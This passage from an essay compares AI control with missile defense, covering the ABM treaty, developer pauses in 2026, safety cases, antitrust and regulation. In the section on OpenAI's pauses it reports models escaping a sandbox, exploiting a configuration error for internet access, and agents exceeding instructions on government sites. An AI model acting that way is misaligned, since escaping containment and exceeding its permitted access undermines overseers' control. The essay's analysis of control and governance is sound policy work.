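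One objection to Wentworth is that several of his routes to disaster are failures of management. A company's leaders may never ask their safety team for help, may want the team mainly for show, or may adopt a weakened version of its solution. Technical research of any kind seems unlikely to fix these failures, so they are hardly a reason to prefer other research to control. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding makes organizations behave better. When a field is as well understood as electrical engineering, managers can apply its results, regulators can base rules on them, and ordinary researchers are less likely to fool themselves. If he is right, basic research on alignment has a benefit that control lacks. But that understanding would take time to develop, and early models could cause a catastrophe first.

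Some critics would think better of control if its supporters tied it to a plan to pause superintelligence development. Redwood Research already wants companies to hold off on wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker models can do the necessary work, which could be decades. The two sides still disagree about how much research effort control deserves, but both think it would be much more valuable if developers kept AI capabilities within the bound.

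## Keeping the adversary within the limit

A developer can keep its models within the limit by not training or using stronger ones. Missile defenders have no such control over the enemy's missiles, so they have had to negotiate, and for thirty years they relied mainly on a treaty.

### The treaty that limited missile defenses

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. Neither country could defend its whole territory or base interceptors at sea, in the air or in orbit.

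The argument for limiting interceptors, which McNamara had pressed in the 1960s, was that each side needed to be sure that enough of its missiles would get through to deter the other. Suppose Soviet planners wanted 200 warheads to arrive. If the United States built 1,000 interceptors, cautious planners would assume that every one worked and build 1,200 warheads. If only 100 interceptors then hit their targets, 1,100 warheads would arrive, and Americans would be much worse off than with no defense. Limiting interceptors removed that reason to build more missiles. On the same day, the two countries also agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers for five years.

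The negotiators chose limits that each side could check. Large radars take years to build and are visible to satellites, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outward, where they would be of little use for guiding a national defense. In 1983 American intelligence found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inland. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The dispute took six years to settle, but construction was also slow, and the radar had never gone into operation.

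President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. He argued that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended, and that it stopped the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

### Whether defenses drove Russia and China to new weapons

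The day after the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, Russia renounced START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, and said they were Russia's answer to American missile defense. Chinese officials have long objected that even a small defense threatens a small arsenal, because interceptors might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's warhead stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024.

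Supporters of the withdrawal point out that Russia's deployed arsenal shrank afterward. In May 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to limit themselves to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. Russia would have had to replace its aging Soviet missiles even without the withdrawal. China's expansion came almost two decades after the withdrawal, when the United States still had only 44 interceptors. China may also have had other motives, such as fear of American precision weapons or preparation for a war over Taiwan.

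American defenses probably affected what kinds of weapons Russia built more than how many. The evidence fits this claim better than it fits a general arms race. A nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean is hard to explain unless its designers wanted to avoid missile defenses. The skeptics are right that Soviet work on gliders dates to the 1980s, but Reagan was then promising a shield against every missile, so that work may also have been a response to missile defense.

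New START also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 with no successor. Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but such an arrangement includes no inspections, and either side can drop it at any time.

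None of these treaties brought Russia within the bound of a limited defense, since 44 interceptors could not have stopped 1,550 warheads. North Korea's own promises came closer to keeping an adversary within that bound. It agreed in 1999 to stop testing long-range missiles while it talked with the United States, and it flew none until 2006. It announced another halt in 2018 and resumed ICBM tests in 2022. Each pause lasted several years, but North Korea could keep developing missiles on the ground, and it alone decided when to resume flight tests.

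### Why the developer's choice matters so much

An AI developer can keep its adversary within the limit without the adversary's consent, because a model above the limit cannot exist until some developer spends a great deal of money to train it. This is the greatest advantage of AI control and the weakest point in the comparison with missile defense. The Pentagon has to guess how good North Korean decoys will be in ten years and build for that, whereas a developer can find out what its safeguards withstand and hold its models below that level until the safeguards improve.

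The advantage depends on the developer actually stopping. Let k be the chance that it does when it reaches the limit, and m the chance that a model it believes to be within the limit is really beyond it. Then

P(outside) = (1 − k) + k × m

The table uses m = 2 percent and the failure rates from the earlier worked example, 1 percent inside the bound and 90 percent outside.

| Chance that the developer stops at the limit | P(outside) | Total risk |
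|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% |

If a developer stops nine times in ten, perfect tests would lower the total risk only from 11.5 to 9.9 percent, while always stopping would lower it to 2.8 percent.

This power is limited even for a well-intentioned developer. The developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained the model at least partway, so a rule that applies only to release comes too late to prevent harms during training. If someone steals the model's parameters, they can run it without safeguards. And a developer's restraint applies only to its own models.

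### What developers did in 2026

Many companies once promised to stop if they reached such a point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of company policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, but the company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

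Nine months later Anthropic did delay its own training, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's parameters before starting. In the quoted passage, he also says no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

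The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is on hold. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a complete six-week stop would have avoided about 30 percent growth in time horizons, compared with about 2 percent for a three-day delay.

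That is a fair measure of how much the delay slowed development, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to secure and align the next model. Six weeks of security work could be worth a lot if it prevents a theft. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic faked a pause it had announced so publicly.

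OpenAI paused training after things had gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and announced on October 23 that it had resumed training (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). When it paused in September, the company was also reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause"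 again.

Besides changing its schedule, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds through a central system, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A model crossing a capability threshold seems to have had less effect than these incidents. On September 1, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for release, which was consistent with its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level but does not treat it as a ceiling.

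Developers do use their power to stop, but only for days or weeks, and usually after an incident. Nobody has yet seen one hold a model back for a year because it was too capable for its safeguards. The value of k in the table above is for a pause of that kind, and a six-week delay is weak evidence about it.

### Safety cases as a condition of use

Developers could make stopping the default by requiring a safety case before each new step and going ahead only once a reviewer accepts it. The people who want to go ahead would then have to show that the model is safe, rather than a worried employee having to prove that it is dangerous. For a control argument, they would have to state how strong a model the safeguards can withstand.

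OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. By November the company required one review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody designed.

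The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong way to slow AI down at present. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies may carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval.

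A developer can allow for the time it takes to stop. If it takes two months to notice a problem, argue about it and stop, models improve by a factor of about 1.5 in that time at METR's rate, so the developer should begin to stop at about two-thirds of the limit. Westover's point about judgment is harder to answer. A control argument is easier to test than an argument about a model's goals, but any weakness in the red team behind it also weakens the argument. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

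### Why one company's limit tends to give way

Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley explains why a company that fears AI might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if it develops advanced AI first and 60 percent if a rival does. If it has an even chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent if it stays in the race and 60 percent if it drops out.

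The arithmetic is right, but every company can apply it to itself. If each believes it is the careful one, all of them race, and the racing may lower both numbers. The calculation also assumes that dropping out would not affect the other companies. In this example, dropping out would be the better choice if it raised the rivals' chance of success from 60 to more than 70 percent, for instance by persuading a government to act. Amodei claims that Anthropic influences its rivals through a "race to the top", in which they copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence, and that its own standards are still woefully inadequate.

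A company that keeps its word can't hold the rest of the industry to the limit. If six developers each had a 90 percent chance of stopping at the limit, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would stop would be about 53 percent. But the decisions are linked, because once one company goes past the limit, the others have more reason to follow.

Employees seem to see the problem similarly. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

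### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law could prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, because it forbids many agreements between competitors. A joint decision to delay better products looks much like a cartel restricting output. Good motives are not a complete defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

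In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A week after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

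Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, and his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both can be right, since a company may lawfully adopt a safety rule on its own or ask Congress to impose one on all companies, but an agreement with rivals on how fast to improve models is legally much riskier. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal limit would avoid most of the difficulty because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

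### What the law requires now

Current laws mostly require developers to have a plan and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains which capability thresholds they use and what they will do when a model reaches one. They must follow this framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not set the thresholds or require a company to stop when a model reaches one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of any developer subject to these duties.

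The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice promise to proceed with development or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. This promise is the nearest thing to a duty to stop, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, outside Europe.

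OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with both sets of rules and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The law therefore gives some force to a limit that the developer set for itself and can change.

The United States has no federal law that sets such a limit. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

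### What a shared limit would need

For a limit to hold between rivals who do not trust one another, it needs a measure they all accept, a way to check compliance, and a consequence for violations. The 1972 treaty limited the number of interceptors and sites, each side checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite, and either could respond to a serious violation by withdrawing and building its own defenses.

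The hardest part for AI is choosing what to measure. A limit on dangerous capabilities would address the danger directly, but companies and regulators would argue over every test. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This is closer to the treaty's limit on radars, because data centers, like those radars, are large and slow to build. But computing power is a cruder measure of danger, since better methods let developers do more with the same computers.

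Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly stronger model, during which the company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Dates are easier to agree on than capabilities, though someone still has to decide which models count as significantly stronger. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effects of a waiting period with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

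| | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

These estimates assume that developers apply the wait to each new model. The estimates also rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland views the wait more favorably and calls it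 non-negligible, partly because it gives a company practice.

For verification, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, modeled on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would serve the same purpose for AI as on-site inspections did for New START. Anthropic committed to this in September. OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Participation is voluntary for now, so a company that disliked the evaluators' findings could end the arrangement. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators.

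He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments, because risk assessment is still primitive. The power would supply the missing consequence and give the decision to people who don't earn money from the model, which is one of the conditions for a sound bound that nuclear regulators have struggled to meet.

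An American law would not bind China. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research "an extra year or two", but he estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. Even if American companies gave up their whole lead, they would gain at most a year, unless export controls on chips or better security slowed China too. Amodei supports both measures and wants talks with China on safety, but he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

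Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. The 1972 treaty is some encouragement for this plan, since two hostile governments accepted limits without trusting each other. But an AI deal would be harder to verify, because those governments could count each other's interceptors by satellite, and satellites can't show what a data center is training.
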